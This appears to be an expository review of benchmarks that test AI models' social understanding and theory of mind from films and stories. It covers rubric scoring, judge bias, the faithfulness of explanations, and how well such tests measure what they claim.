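Recall measures how complete the answer is, precision measures how much of what it claims is correct, and F1 combines the two. For example, one question asks how Elphaba's view of her teacher, Madame Morrible, changes in *Wicked*. The three core claims are that Elphaba first sees her as a protective mentor, then realises that she supports the Wizard's persecution of Animals, and finally regards her as an enemy. The context claim is that Morrible's training deepened Elphaba's trust.

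Suppose an answer makes the first two core claims and the context claim, but ends by saying that Elphaba still considers Morrible a friend. It makes two of the three core claims, so its recall is 2/3, or 0.67. It makes three claims in total and contradicts one, so its precision is 3/4, or 0.75, and its F1 is 0.71. Without the ending, recall would still be 0.67, but precision would be 1 and F1 0.80.

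This kind of precision covers only the claims in the rubric, so an answer can include an entirely invented scene without losing credit, as long as the scene doesn't contradict a listed claim. Low precision also doesn't necessarily mean that a model made many false claims. One small model, given only subtitles, contradicted just 0.5% of the rubric claims but had an average precision of 0.011. The averages make sense only if answers that neither assert nor contradict any rubric claim count as zero.

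### How complete were the answers?

The table shows the results for Qwen3.6. The video had no sound and one frame every five seconds, and the captions described ten-second stretches of film. The last column is an automatic, word-based measure of hedging in the answers.

| What Qwen3.6 received | Recall | Precision | F1 | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenplay | 0.472 | 0.667 | 0.505 | 0.34 |
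| Subtitles | 0.149 | 0.261 | 0.165 | 0.77 |
| Captions | 0.013 | 0.041 | 0.016 | 0.89 |
| Captions and subtitles | 0.222 | 0.368 | 0.244 | 0.58 |
| Video | 0.086 | 0.172 | 0.099 | 0.01 |
| Video and subtitles | 0.279 | 0.452 | 0.304 | 0.12 |

The researchers conclude that subtitles and captions leave out visual evidence needed to answer the questions. The scores are consistent with that conclusion and differ from the multiple-choice results of de Vries and colleagues, whose model did almost as well with a caption as with the video.

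But some of the gain from 0.165 to 0.304 may come from Qwen3.6 hedging less. It hedged much more with subtitles or captions than with video, and an answer that declines the question omits every claim. A rerun that told the model always to give its best answer would help separate the two explanations.

An agent that searched the film with tools scored an F1 of 0.201, lower than the model that received the video and subtitles directly. Giving the agent access to the screenplay raised its score to 0.332, still far below the 0.505 that Qwen3.6 reached by reading the whole screenplay. These results suggest that finding the right scenes was only part of the difficulty.

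With video and subtitles, Qwen3.6 did best on questions about false beliefs (0.44) and worst on questions about the order in which a character learned several facts (0.19). The evidence for the order questions spans 52 minutes on average, compared with 12 minutes for false beliefs. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, the screenplay gave no clear advantage over video and subtitles (0.31 compared with 0.35, each with a margin of about 0.1).

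### How far can the rubrics be trusted?

Even Qwen3.8, the best model when given the screenplay, stated only about half of the core claims. Its answers may have been incomplete, or the rubrics may require points that a sensible viewer wouldn't think to mention.

Another question about *Deadpool & Wolverine* suggests that the rubrics are sometimes at fault. Models had to explain how Wade's approach to Logan changes between their journey and a party at the end. The rubric's core claims are that Wade agrees to form a team with Logan and later trusts him enough to follow his advice. Qwen3.6, given captions and subtitles, answered that Wade went from manipulating Logan to respecting him and being willing to sacrifice himself. That seems a reasonable summary, but it got no credit for either core claim. The results include no scores for human viewers, so it is unclear how often someone who understood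 the film would lose marks in the same way.

Two people checked a sample of 150 questions and 494 claims. Both would have kept 83.3% of the questions, and both judged 80.4% of the claims to be factually supported. Their raw agreement was between 80.6% and 96.6%, depending on the criterion, but the researchers acknowledge that agreement adjusted for chance was limited. Two people who each approved 90% of the questions at random would agree on 82% of them. The check therefore gives some evidence that most of the questions are usable, but little that the two people could reliably agree on which were bad.

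The benchmark also relies heavily on one family of models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Sol wrote the questions and verified the claims, and Luna marked the answers. When two other models marked a sample of the same answers, each pair of the three judges agreed with a kappa between 0.71 and 0.78. One of the two was Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the marks don't depend entirely on OpenAI's models. However, the test compared models only with one another, and all three could mark some answers in a way that a human marker would reject.

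The published results come from open models, so no OpenAI model benefited from a test written and judged by its own model family. A future comparison that included GPT-5.6 would have this problem. The Qwen models may already have a slight advantage because a related model built the belief records.

### Asking before and after an event

Linking questions also reduces the effect of lucky guesses. With four options, random guessing gets both questions in a pair right only 6.25% of the time. Pairs can also expose a consistent mistake. For example, a model might always answer as if the characters already knew how the scene ends. It could then correctly answer every question about the moment after a revelation but miss every question about the moment before it. It would get 50% of the individual questions right, but no complete pairs.

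Video-MME v2, one of the benchmarks Piercy and colleagues tested, scores questions in groups of four and gives less credit for isolated right answers. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 68.2% of the individual questions right but had a group score of 51.5%. Without the video, the two figures were 26.7% and 10.2%. Grouping therefore reduced the model's score by more than half when it answered without the video, but by only about a quarter when it had the video.

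AffToM pairs some of its questions about nested beliefs and emotions, such as how a husband thinks his wife feels before and after she finds a genuine medical report. Hu and colleagues collected 258 videos averaging 6.1 minutes, mostly short dramas and clips from films and television. A model listed the events, the people involved and their changing mental states, and software turned these into a graph of who interacted with whom. Qwen3-VL-32B then wrote questions by starting from one person's belief or feeling and adding observers, up to three levels deep, as in what A thinks B believes C feels.

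After automatic filtering, four computer-science students spent about 150 hours checking the remaining questions against the videos. The final test has 1,822 multiple-choice questions and 100 open ones. About 755 of the multiple-choice ones are nested, and the rest are about one person's preferences, hidden intentions and similar matters.

GPT-5-mini gave each open answer two scores from 1 to 5, one for the emotion and one for the facts. The last column of the table averages the two scores.

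| | Individual, video | Nested, video | Nested, video and subtitles | Open answers, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.8% | 37.2% | 40.4% | 1.64 |
| Qwen3.5-4B after training | 65.5% | 50.6% | 52.7% | 2.03 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69.3% | 45.0% | 51.8% | 2.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 52.1% | 57.0% | 3.03 |
| People | 92.1% | 84.5% | – | – |

The human scores come from five graduate students, who answered 50 questions each. Only 110 of these questions were nested, but the students' lead over GPT-5.5 on them is far too large to be due to chance. Part of the lead may come from the dialogue, since subtitles raised GPT-5.5's nested score by 4.9 points.

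Some models' mistakes were about timing. In one scene, a man in a shop puts on a balaclava and picks up a cleaver. A frightened woman sprays him and calls him a bad person. The question is what he believes she thinks of him before she sprays him. The official answer is that he believes she takes him for an ordinary shopper. Qwen3.5-27B answered that he believes she feels threatened, and cited the spraying as evidence.

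Nested questions can also have debatable answers. In another scene, an imperial concubine tells the Emperor through a door that she is unwell and refuses to let him in. The official answer is that he thinks she is ill. Qwen3.5-27B answered that he thinks she is avoiding him out of guilt, which Hu and colleagues call an unsupported inference. The model may well have invented the guilt, but the Emperor asks whether she doesn't want to see him again, which suggests he suspects a reason other than illness. Each extra level of belief adds another judgement that the scene may not settle.

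### What did training improve?

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on separate questions from the same pipeline. They first used worked examples, most of which started from a particular character's point of view. They then had the model write several answers to each question and rewarded correct choices, correct formatting and reasoning that took the right character's perspective, described mental states accurately and supported the answer with evidence from the video.

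Training raised the nested score by 13.4 points, from 37.2% to 50.6%. A version trained without the three reasoning rewards reached 47.4%, so about three quarters of the gain came from the rest of the training. Some of that gain could come from the model learning how the pipeline writes right and wrong options. The trained model also improved by 4.9 points on Social-IQ 2.0 and by 6.5 on the text-only HiToM. Other people wrote those questions, so the model probably also learned something more general.

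The open answers show a difference that the multiple-choice scores don't. On the nested questions with video, the trained model came within 1.5 points of GPT-5.5 on multiple choice, but its open answers scored a full point lower on the five-point scale. It may have become better at recognising a correct nested belief than at producing one. GPT-5.5 may also write clearer answers, or ones that suit the judge, GPT-5-mini, which is from the same family. GPT-5-mini's marks correlated fairly well with one person's marks on 200 answers (0.73 to 0.79), but those answers came from two Qwen models, so the check can't show whether the judge favours GPT-5.5.

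### Comparing a model's reasons with people's

A test can also ask for the reasons behind a multiple-choice answer. In *Social Genome*, Mathur, Qian and colleagues (2025) had people explain their answers to Social-IQ 2.0 questions step by step. The 5,777 steps are tagged by type of evidence, with visual cues accounting for 44%, words for 27% and tone of voice for 17%. A separate tag marks the 51% of steps that use outside knowledge, for example to recognise a raised arm as the start of a high five.

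Models also had to choose an answer and list their steps with tags. The researchers converted each step into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the model's steps e₁ to eₙ with the human steps hⱼ:

S = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, hⱼ)

The score is the average similarity between each of the model's steps and the most similar human step. No model reached 0.5, although Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the right option 74.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for people. A low score could mean that a model's reasons were poor, or that it found different but equally good evidence. A high score wouldn't prove that the steps were true, because a false statement about, for example, a woman's expression can closely resemble a true one.

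The tags have a similar weakness. Most of the models received no sound but still cited tone of voice. LongVA described a woman's face as dissatisfied and her tone as frustrated, but it had inferred the tone from the picture. When models had no worked examples, LongVA cited more vocal evidence than any other model and so came closest to people on that measure, even though it received no sound. The measure counts steps that cite the voice, whether or not the model had access to it.

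In *SOCIAL CAPTION*, Mathur, Thumu and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the social information relevant to a question, then had people rate the descriptions. Six ratings from 1 to 5 were added to give a total between 6 and 30. The table compares these ratings with multiple-choice accuracy when models had video frames and a transcript.

| Model | Multiple choice | Description, rated by people | Description, rated by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
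|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 25.9 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 24.4 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 70.0% | 23.5 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 68.4% | 8.9 | 6.9 |

The last two models have the same underlying language model and nearly the same multiple-choice accuracy, but people rated their descriptions very differently. Qwen2.5-Omni may have chosen options without understanding much of the scene, or it may understand scenes better than it can describe them. Mathur and colleagues suggest that its design for fast responses in live conversation may have made it worse at writing coherent descriptions. Two of the six ratings are for detail and for following the instructions, so the total partly measures writing. A model that struggles to write coherent descriptions would also do badly on a long rubric, even if it understood the scene.

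Most of the model judges gave higher ratings than people did and mildly favoured their own answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its own descriptions 3.4 points higher than people did, but rated Qwen2.5-VL's slightly lower. The researchers recommend using such ratings to rank models rather than as absolute scores. The judge for *LF-VideoQA* decides whether an answer contains a particular claim, which leaves less room for this kind of preference.

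### Does an explanation show how the model reached its answer?

A good explanation may have little to do with how the model chose its answer. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025), which studies images, defines faithful reasoning as reasoning that accurately and completely reflects the process behind the answer. Matching a rubric or resembling a person's reasons doesn't show that an explanation is faithful in this sense. Hu and colleagues call one of their rewards "faithfulness", but it measures whether claims about the characters agree with the interaction graph, not whether those claims influenced the model's answer.

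There is evidence that a model's explanation can be inconsistent with its answer. *Video-R2* (2025) found that video models' reasoning often sounds coherent but matches neither their final answer nor the video. *Chains That See, Answers That Don't* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers paraphrased or corrupted a model's reasoning and often found the reasoning inconsistent with the answer.

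An explanation can also influence the answer and still be false. *When Thinking Drifts* (2025) describes how a model generates a false visual detail early in its reasoning, then bases the rest on it. If each step is correct with probability 1 − ε, an explanation of T steps has no errors with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ. At 95% per step, a ten-step explanation would have no errors only about 60% of the time.

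A model's explanation isn't enough to establish why it chose an answer. On the question about the man in the balaclava, Qwen3.5-27B cited the spraying, so it appears to have used information from later in the scene. But the balaclava and cleaver alone could have led it to answer that the woman feels threatened, and it could have added the spraying as a justification. An experimenter could test this by ending the video just before the woman uses the spray and asking again. If the model switched to the official answer, the later events probably caused the mistake. If it still answered that she feels threatened, it didn't need the spraying to reach that answer, although the spraying might have contributed the first time.

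People's explanations need the same caution. Mathur and colleagues acknowledge that people, like models, may not fully capture in words why they made an inference. Their annotators also saw the answer options before writing their reasons, so some of those reasons may justify a choice that the options had suggested.

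## Does a high score show social understanding?

A high score is evidence of social understanding only if the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability its makers say it measures. For a film test, this depends on four claims:

1. To answer the questions, a model has to work out what a character thinks, wants, feels or perceives.
2. It needs the film to do this.
3. The official answers are right.
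4. A model that does well on these questions would also do well in new and unusual situations.

Each claim can be true of some questions and false of others.

### Checking the claims on single questions

One MoMentS question asks why a woman with long hair didn't protect herself from a man. The official answer is that he came up behind her and she didn't see him. The viewer can see the man but the woman can't, so the question seems to require taking her point of view.

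A model could answer the question correctly without keeping track of what the woman can see. It could describe the scene as "a man approaches a woman from behind" and choose the option that matches, or rely on the rule that people can't see what is behind them. If there were a mirror in front of her, a model that kept track of what she could see would change its answer, but a model that used the rule would not. The film has no version with a mirror, so the question can't distinguish the two models.

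The wording also helps a model guess the answer. "Didn't protect herself" implies an attack, and surprise is a familiar reason for not reacting. Small models' scores without the film show that they can answer some questions this way.

The official answer is probably correct here, because the film shows where the man was. The answer about the old man who hands over a beer and leaves the cabin is less certain. According to the official answer, he wants the bearded man to follow him so they can talk outside. The annotators had watched the whole film before writing their questions, so the annotator may have known from a later scene that the two men do talk outside. The model sees the film only up to the moment asked about, when the old man could just as well be making peace and going to bed.

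Other questions vary in how much social understanding they require. A model may be able to tell that a young woman is annoyed and an old woman is angry just by labeling their facial expressions, without knowing what either woman wants or believes. The question about the young man who sarcastically asks whether someone likes his work requires more, because his literal words suggest the wrong answer. Researchers could sort the questions by giving a model a purely physical description of each scene and seeing which ones it could still answer. Correct answers to those questions would be weak evidence that a model infers mental states.

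MoMentS provides little evidence about how well models handle new and unusual situations, because all its films come from one YouTube channel and none has an altered version. The best evidence on this comes from written stories.

### Three ways to answer without the picture

A model that ignores the picture could choose the right answer about the beer for any of these reasons:

- **Answer-set bias.** The option's wording resembles that of other right answers.
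- **Stock knowledge.** In stories, a man who hands someone a drink and walks out often wants a private word.
- **Inference from dialogue.** The transcript shows that the two men have something to settle and that other people in the cabin are listening. (These details are invented.)

Answer-set bias has nothing to do with people, and stock knowledge is about people in general rather than this old man. Inference from dialogue is about him, and it can be full social understanding. People who listen to a radio play work out what the characters want without seeing them, and we still say they understand the characters.

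Some evidence suggests that people themselves reach similar judgements in different ways. *Introducing MASC* (Dziobek, Fleck and colleagues, 2006) tested 19 adults with Asperger syndrome and a comparison group of 20 others on questions about a film. In the comparison group, people who scored higher on the film also tended to be better at recognising emotions in photographs of faces (a correlation of 0.72). In the Asperger group, film scores were instead related to scores on written stories (0.47). Dziobek and colleagues suggest that this group may have compensated for difficulty with faces by relying on what the characters said, though they call the idea speculative and the groups were small. Even so, correctly interpreting a character from her words seems to be a way of understanding her.

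Villa-Cueva and colleagues found that models relied mostly on text as evidence. This is a weakness in a multimodal model, which will go wrong when a face contradicts the words, but it doesn't show that the models lack social understanding. Using the picture doesn't show that they have it either, since a model can match a frown to the word "angry" without understanding anything else about the scene.

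An experimenter could separate the three explanations by editing the transcript to make a different option correct, without changing the question or options. The table shows which option a model would choose if one explanation fully accounted for its answers.

| Explanation | Options alone | Question and options | Edited transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-set bias | Original answer | Original answer | Original answer |
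| Stock knowledge | No reliable choice | Original answer, if the story is a familiar one | Original answer, if the story is a familiar one |
| Inference from dialogue | No reliable choice | No reliable choice | New right answer |

The edits should not repeat words from the new right answer, or a model could find that answer by matching them. Real models probably mix the three routes, so the result would be an estimate of how often each route decides the answer.

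### What happened when researchers changed the stories?

The best-known sceptical study, *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023), tested 15 language models on six sets of written questions, including false-belief stories. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintended hints. The highest score on the questions about the behaviour of animated triangles and circles was 96%. On the questions about tactless remarks, GPT-4 scored 27%, less than it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

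The researchers also changed small details in stories like the Sally-Anne test to reverse the right answer. In one version, the containers are transparent, so the object's owner can see where it is when she returns.

| Version of the story | Older OpenAI model (text-davinci-002) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original false-belief story | – | 97.5% |
| Someone tells the owner about the move | – | 83.3% |
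| The question is about the other person | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| The object is on a container instead of in it | 71.4% | 0% |
| The containers are transparent | 66.7% | 0% |

The 73 examples are divided among five versions, so each percentage is based on about 15 on average. Even so, guessing can't explain the two zeros, because a model that guessed between two places would be right about half the time. GPT-4 was wrong every time, apparently because it answered as if each story were the familiar one.

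Shapira and colleagues offer two possible reasons. People rarely write down the obvious, and a story in which the owner simply sees her object is dull, so a model trained on human writing may predict a surprising outcome. Models trained to be helpful may also treat every detail in a prompt as relevant, such as a misleading label that the character can't read.

These results are from 2023 and don't show how current models would do on the same stories. However, two models from 2026 made a similar mistake on CoMMET's question about the father and the cookie.

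Shapira and colleagues criticised earlier work by the psychologist Michal Kosinski for using only false-belief stories, which a model could get right by always answering as if the character is mistaken. The later version of that work, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), prevents this. Each of its 40 tasks has a false-belief story, three closely matched true-belief stories, and reversed versions of all four. A model must answer all 16 prompts correctly to pass a task.

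If a model answers each prompt correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it passes a 16-prompt task with probability p¹⁶. A model guessing between two answers would pass about one task in 65,000, and a model that was right 90% of the time would pass about 19%. GPT-4 passed 75%, which under this assumption would require about 98% accuracy on single prompts.

In the same year, GPT-4 did very well on one demanding set of controls but failed completely on some other changes to the stories. Controls only rule out the shortcuts their designers thought of. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. That seems too strict, because adults also got some of CoMMET's stories wrong. A more useful standard is whether the failures follow a pattern, as GPT-4's did when the object was in plain sight.

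### Do a model's judgements fit together?

Even a model that answers every question correctly could be using a different rule for each kind of story. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether GPT-4o's judgements were consistent with one another. They view theory of mind as literally a theory, a single set of principles about how beliefs and desires cause behaviour, used for both prediction and explanation.

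In the first scenario, a man called Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt gives the real contents, what Jason believes they are, and which fruit he likes, then asks which container he would open. There are 9 combinations of contents, 9 of beliefs and 3 of likes, which makes 243 prompts.

Jason should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box has nothing he likes and the basket has something he does. This is true of 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and likes, or about 15%. GPT-4o did better than answering "box" every time. Its predictions agreed best with the one of several rule-based models of Jason's choice that included his beliefs, his likes and the walk to the basket.

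The second scenario has the same logical structure but takes place at a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is action, romance or both. The early film corresponds to the box and the late one to the basket, so someone who applies the same principles to both scenarios should give matching answers. The researchers also reversed the task, telling GPT-4o what the character did and asking what he believed or liked. The table shows the correlation between its answers in the two scenarios, where 1 would be perfect.

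| What GPT-4o had to judge | Correlation between scenarios | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Actions | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Beliefs and likes together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |
| Likes | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |

Finally, the researchers checked whether GPT-4o's explanations fitted its own predictions within each scenario. They used its predictions to calculate what it ought to infer, following Bayes' rule:

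P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) · P(m)

Here m is the mental state to infer, a is the action, and n stands for the other mental states. GPT-4o's actual inferences matched the calculated ones poorly. A more lenient check required only that GPT-4o predict the action from the mental state it had inferred. For example, if GPT-4o explains Jason's walk to the basket by saying that he dislikes apples, it should also predict that Jason would walk to the basket if he disliked apples. In both scenarios, GPT-4o fell short of full consistency on this check too.

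Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a theory of mind. An advantage of their consistency checks is that they don't assume a model must think like a person, so a model with strange but stable ideas about Jason would pass. The researchers also describe GPT-4o's predictions and inferences as unrelated, which is a stronger claim than saying they aren't fully consistent.

The two scenarios may not be as equivalent as the researchers intended. Waiting an extra 85 minutes is a much bigger nuisance than walking 50 steps, so a sensible person might walk to the basket for an orange but not wait for a romance. The study also compared GPT-4o with rules instead of people, so it doesn't show how consistent people would be across the two scenarios. It tested one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and took its answer from the probabilities of the next word. A model that reasons first might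 be more consistent. The researchers expect other language models to have similar problems but leave the question open.

Psychologists also disagree about whether people have a single theory. Cuzzolin describes a rival account in which people imagine themselves in someone else's place and ask what they would do with that person's beliefs and desires. Someone who did this might predict behaviour well at a fruit stall but badly at a film festival because they had never been to a festival. Uneven performance across settings is less surprising on this account, though a conflict between predictions and explanations within one setting would still be strange.

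People also use scripts and stereotypes. A diner who sees a waiter approach with a notepad expects him to take an order, and doesn't need to think about the waiter's beliefs. This usually works, so relying on scripts and stereotypes doesn't by itself distinguish a model from a person. Social understanding shows in whether the person or model drops the script when the evidence contradicts it. If the waiter is crying, most diners will stop thinking about their order. GPT-4 kept to the script of the false-belief story even when the containers were transparent.

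Film questions could test consistency too, since MoMentS has several about each film. If a model answers that the old man left the cabin to get the bearded man alone, it should also predict that the old man will be frustrated if a third man comes along. Checking such answers together would show whether the model attributes consistent mental states to the old man, which scoring each answer separately can't show.

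### What can film tests for people add?

Psychologists used film to test people's social understanding long before multimodal models existed. Dziobek and colleagues introduced one such test, the Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition (MASC), in research on Asperger syndrome. Viewers watch a 15-minute film about four people at a dinner party, and the tester stops it at set points to ask what a character is thinking, feeling or trying to do.

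In one scene, Cliff arrives first and enjoys telling Sandra about his holiday in Sweden. Then Michael arrives and dominates the conversation. Sandra, slightly annoyed, glances at Cliff and asks Michael whether he has ever been to Sweden. The right explanation for her question is that she wants to bring Cliff back into the conversation. Wrong answers include that she wants to know whether Michael has something interesting to say about Sweden, and that she wants to know which man has the better story. Taken literally, her question suggests a wrong answer, and a viewer who missed the earlier conversation would have little reason to connect Sweden with Cliff.

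The official answers also have a firmer basis than one annotator's reading. The researchers wrote the script, so they knew what each character was supposed to be thinking. They kept a question only if the actors' performance conveyed the intended mental state, and then tried the questions on 30 people. MoMentS questions come from films that other people wrote, and the annotators could rely only on the finished scene.

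The MASC includes questions that don't involve mental states, such as which drinks the characters had. These control questions help distinguish viewers who misjudge people from viewers who weren't following the film. The original four were too easy for this, as both groups of participants averaged 3.9 out of 4. The researchers wanted harder ones that would require viewers to combine information from different parts of the film. *Psychopathology and Theory of Mind in patients with personality disorders* describes a version with six control questions about physical events.

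MoMentS has no control questions, but they would be easy to add. For the woman who was attacked, a control question could ask which direction the man came from.

| | Right about why she didn't protect herself | Wrong about why she didn't protect herself |
|---|---|---|
| **Right about the man's direction** | May have inferred what she could see | Saw what happened but not what it meant for her |
| **Wrong about the man's direction** | Probably guessed or used another clue | May have missed what happened |

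If the model answered many mental-state questions correctly but got the accompanying control questions wrong, its score would overstate how well it understood the scenes.

**Wrong options that identify the mistake.** The first version of the MASC had open answers. For the later multiple-choice version, the researchers based the wrong options on mistakes people had actually made. Each wrong option represents one of three types of error, which *Social Cognition Capacities as Predictors of Outcome in Mentalization-Based Treatment (MBT)* defines as follows:

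- An excessive answer assumes more about someone's mental state than most observers would find reasonable.
- An insufficient answer refers to a mental state but is imprecise or incorrect.
- An answer with no theory of mind gives a reason that isn't mental, such as a physical cause.

For the old man with the beer, an excessive option might be that he is luring the bearded man outside to humiliate him. An insufficient one might be that he is feeling generous, and one with no theory of mind might be that the cabin is too hot. (All three are invented.) A model's wrong answers, unlike its total score, would then show whether it tends to infer plots that aren't there or to miss motives.

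### How did Gemini do on the MASC?

Refoua, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *The next frontier in mindreading?*, gave the multiple-choice MASC to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, with the film's picture and sound. Gemini scored between 36 and 40 out of 45 across six runs, averaging 38.5. A comparison group of 1,230 American students averaged 33.2. Gemini also answered all the control questions correctly.

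Gemini's average score is 0.92 standard deviations above the students' average, which is a large difference. If the students' scores follow a normal curve, about 18% of students would score higher than Gemini's average. The p-value of 0.025 overstates the evidence for a difference, because the calculation treats six runs of one model as six independent people. The runs gave very similar answers, so they provide little evidence of how Gemini would do on a different film.

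The MASC's wrong options allowed the researchers to compare mistakes as well.

| Type of error | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive | 41.0% | 47.0% |
| Insufficient | 46.2% | 34.8% |
| No theory of mind | 12.8% | 18.3% |

The two patterns did not differ significantly. But Gemini made only 39 errors across all six runs, and many were probably the same error repeated, so the test could have missed a substantial difference.

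Individual mistakes are more informative. In one scene, a woman responds to a sexist comment by giving the man who made it a job in the kitchen. Gemini described her "sly smile" and correctly suggested that she might be enjoying some payback, but then chose the answer that she wanted to get him involved in the cooking. The MASC classes this as an error with no theory of mind, even though Gemini had described the relevant mental state. The category is based only on the chosen option, so it can misrepresent the reasoning behind it.

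Refoua and colleagues think Gemini is unlikely to have learned the answers in training, because the test is available only under licence and Gemini couldn't identify it or list its questions. At least one item was public, since the 2006 paper includes the question about Sweden with sample answers, but one item would hardly explain a lead of more than five points.

A bigger problem is that the score may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of such tests, lists studies in which people with schizophrenia, depression or autism did worse on the MASC, which supports using the test to detect social difficulties in people. As Shapira and colleagues point out, there is also evidence that a person's success on one theory-of-mind task can indicate a broader ability, but this doesn't automatically carry over to models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later model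 than the one that outscored the students, did far worse than people on questions about mime. The tests differ in format as well as content, but a person who outscored most students on the MASC would not be expected to struggle so badly with mime.

### What can't film show?

A film test measures how well a model understands what filmmakers meant to convey. A film character has no thoughts beyond those the script, the actor and the audience supply. An actor playing a jealous man wants viewers to notice the jealousy, while a jealous man in real life may try hard to hide it.

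One alternative is to film people without a script and ask them afterwards what they were thinking. This gives better evidence of what people really thought than a scripted film does, but the situations are less rich. Dziobek and colleagues describe a test by Herbert Roeyers and colleagues, who secretly filmed two strangers waiting for a board-game experiment and interviewed them straight afterwards to get the official answers. Little happened in the ten minutes or so of waiting, the range of mental states was narrow, and viewers gave few right answers. The interviews also depend on people remembering their thoughts and being honest about them.

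A director can use a close-up to show that a face matters, or cut from a woman to the man behind her to show that she is in danger. A person in the room would have to decide where to look. Music can also reveal the mood before anyone speaks. The MASC avoids music, pointed camera work and fast scene changes by design. MoMentS uses ordinary short films, which can include all of these, so a model may get some questions right by following the director's hints. Researchers could measure this by filming the same performance twice, once with close-ups and once with a fixed camera that shows the whole room, and comparing the model's scores.

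The right answer about Sandra depends on the cultural norm that a host should include a guest who has gone quiet. Other norms change within a few decades. Dziobek and colleagues give the example of men helping with the cooking, and note that people in their mid-thirties, the same age as the characters, may understand them best. All four characters are white, according to *Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems. The film was made in German and dubbed into English, so viewers of the English version see one actor's face and hear another's voice. MoMentS covers more settings, but its annotators came from only two countries.

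Fixed videos can't test whether a model could take part in a social situation. A viewer can explain Sandra's question after she has asked it, but Sandra had to notice that Cliff was being left out, think of a way to help, and do it without embarrassing Michael, all within a few seconds. She could then see from the men's reactions whether it had worked. Villa-Cueva and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that a realistic interactive test would be hard to build because it would have to simulate complex human behaviour.

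In a real conversation, the other person also reacts to the model. Refoua and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but the effect weakened when recipients learned that the messages came from AI. A model that correctly identifies someone's feelings may still fail to make that person feel understood, and a test with film characters can't measure this because the characters can't respond to the model.
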